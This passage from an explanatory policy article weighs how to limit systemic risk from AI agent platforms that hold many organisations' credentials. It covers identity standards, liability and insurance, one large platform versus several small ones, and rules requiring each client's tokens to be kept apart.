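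Official work on agent identity is at an early stage. The US standards agency NIST began consulting on identity and authorisation for agents in February 2026. Reid and colleagues say that technical standards for verifiable digital identities are mature, but that no widely trusted body issues these identities to agents. They compare the gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. Mohanty wants governments' AI safety institutes to lead work on standards for identifying agents and tracing their actions.

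An identity standard could cover agent platforms in every sector if enough companies adopted it. It would make links between organisations easier to map and incidents easier to reconstruct, but it wouldn't remove any links. A platform holding 700 clients' tokens could identify itself perfectly and still expose all 700 clients in one break-in. Vendors may also adopt incompatible versions, which would make different companies' records hard to combine.

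### Liability and insurance

Making a platform pay for the harm it passes on would give it a direct reason to prevent that harm. But Mohanty finds no settled way to divide liability among the companies that make, supply and use an agent. Even with clear rules, a company with £5 million in assets couldn't pay the £70 million needed to compensate 700 clients that had lost £100,000 each. It would also have little reason to insure against the part it could never pay.

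A law could require the platform to buy insurance, but covering more firms does little to spread a loss that hits them all at once, such as one caused by a shared fault. Insurers can limit what they pay for such losses through exclusions or a cap per event. Since March 2023, for example, Lloyd's of London has required new and renewed standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

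That exclusion doesn't depend on whether the victim used an agent platform. It protects insurers from some very large losses, but the victims still bear those losses and no credentials are removed. Insurers could change the network by charging more for cover on platforms that many of their other customers already use, or by requiring separate token stores. Nagaraj and Lee accept that insurance can spread ordinary, reversible losses, but point out that it can't undo irreversible harm.

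### One large platform or several small ones

A few large platforms are easier to supervise than hundreds of small ones, and they can spread the cost of a security team over many clients. Suppose 1,000 firms either share one platform with a 1% yearly chance of a full break-in or split among ten smaller platforms with a 3% chance each. The large platform exposes ten firms a year on average, while the small ones expose 30. But each year the large platform has a 1% chance of exposing all 1,000 firms at once, which would almost never happen with ten independent platforms.

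The large platform's average advantage may disappear if its size attracts more attacks. If those attacks raised its chance of a break-in to 3%, both arrangements would expose 30 firms a year on average, and the large platform would still have the worse extreme case.

Nagaraj and Lee model this choice from the attacker's side. Attacking a shared supplier is harder and more likely to provoke a police response, so it is worthwhile only if enough firms depend on the supplier. In their illustrative example, an attacker who wants money switches to the shared supplier once 36 firms depend on it, while one who mainly wants disruption switches at five. Better defences raise both numbers. Past attacks by criminals may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from a hostile state.

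Small vendors such as Salesloft and Context.ai can also connect to many organisations, so neither side of this argument fits the recorded cases very well. These vendors may lack both a big company's security budget and a regulator's attention, and breaking up the largest companies wouldn't solve that problem.

### Should separation be mandatory?

A rule could require platforms to keep each client's tokens apart without limiting how many clients they serve. Clients would still benefit from a large security team, and a break-in would do less harm. A stricter rule could ban agents from holding credentials at several organisations, or from operating across sectors.

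The stricter rule would make some agents much less useful, such as one that coordinates a delivery between a supplier, a freight company and a customs broker. Reid and colleagues describe a similar choice in open environments, where an organisation can narrow what its agent may do but makes the agent less capable. People who found the approved agents too limited might connect personal ones instead, and their employers would know less about the links between organisations than before.

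Separation could also reduce competition. If the required changes cost every platform £500,000 a year, a platform with 1,000 clients would pay £500 per client, and one with ten clients would pay £50,000 for each. Small platforms might close, and their clients would move to the hubs that the rule was meant to make safer. A large software company could also use security as a reason to keep rival agents out of its systems. But common standards for identity and permissions could make it easier for a firm to change platforms.

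A rule that applied only above a certain size would avoid much of the cost to small vendors. Nagaraj and Lee argue that requirements should depend on how many others a firm can endanger, not on the firm's own losses. A threshold based on the number of organisations whose tokens a company holds would be more likely to cover a company like Context.ai than a threshold based on revenue or staff. To apply it, a regulator would need each platform to report that number, which none of the rules described here seems to require.
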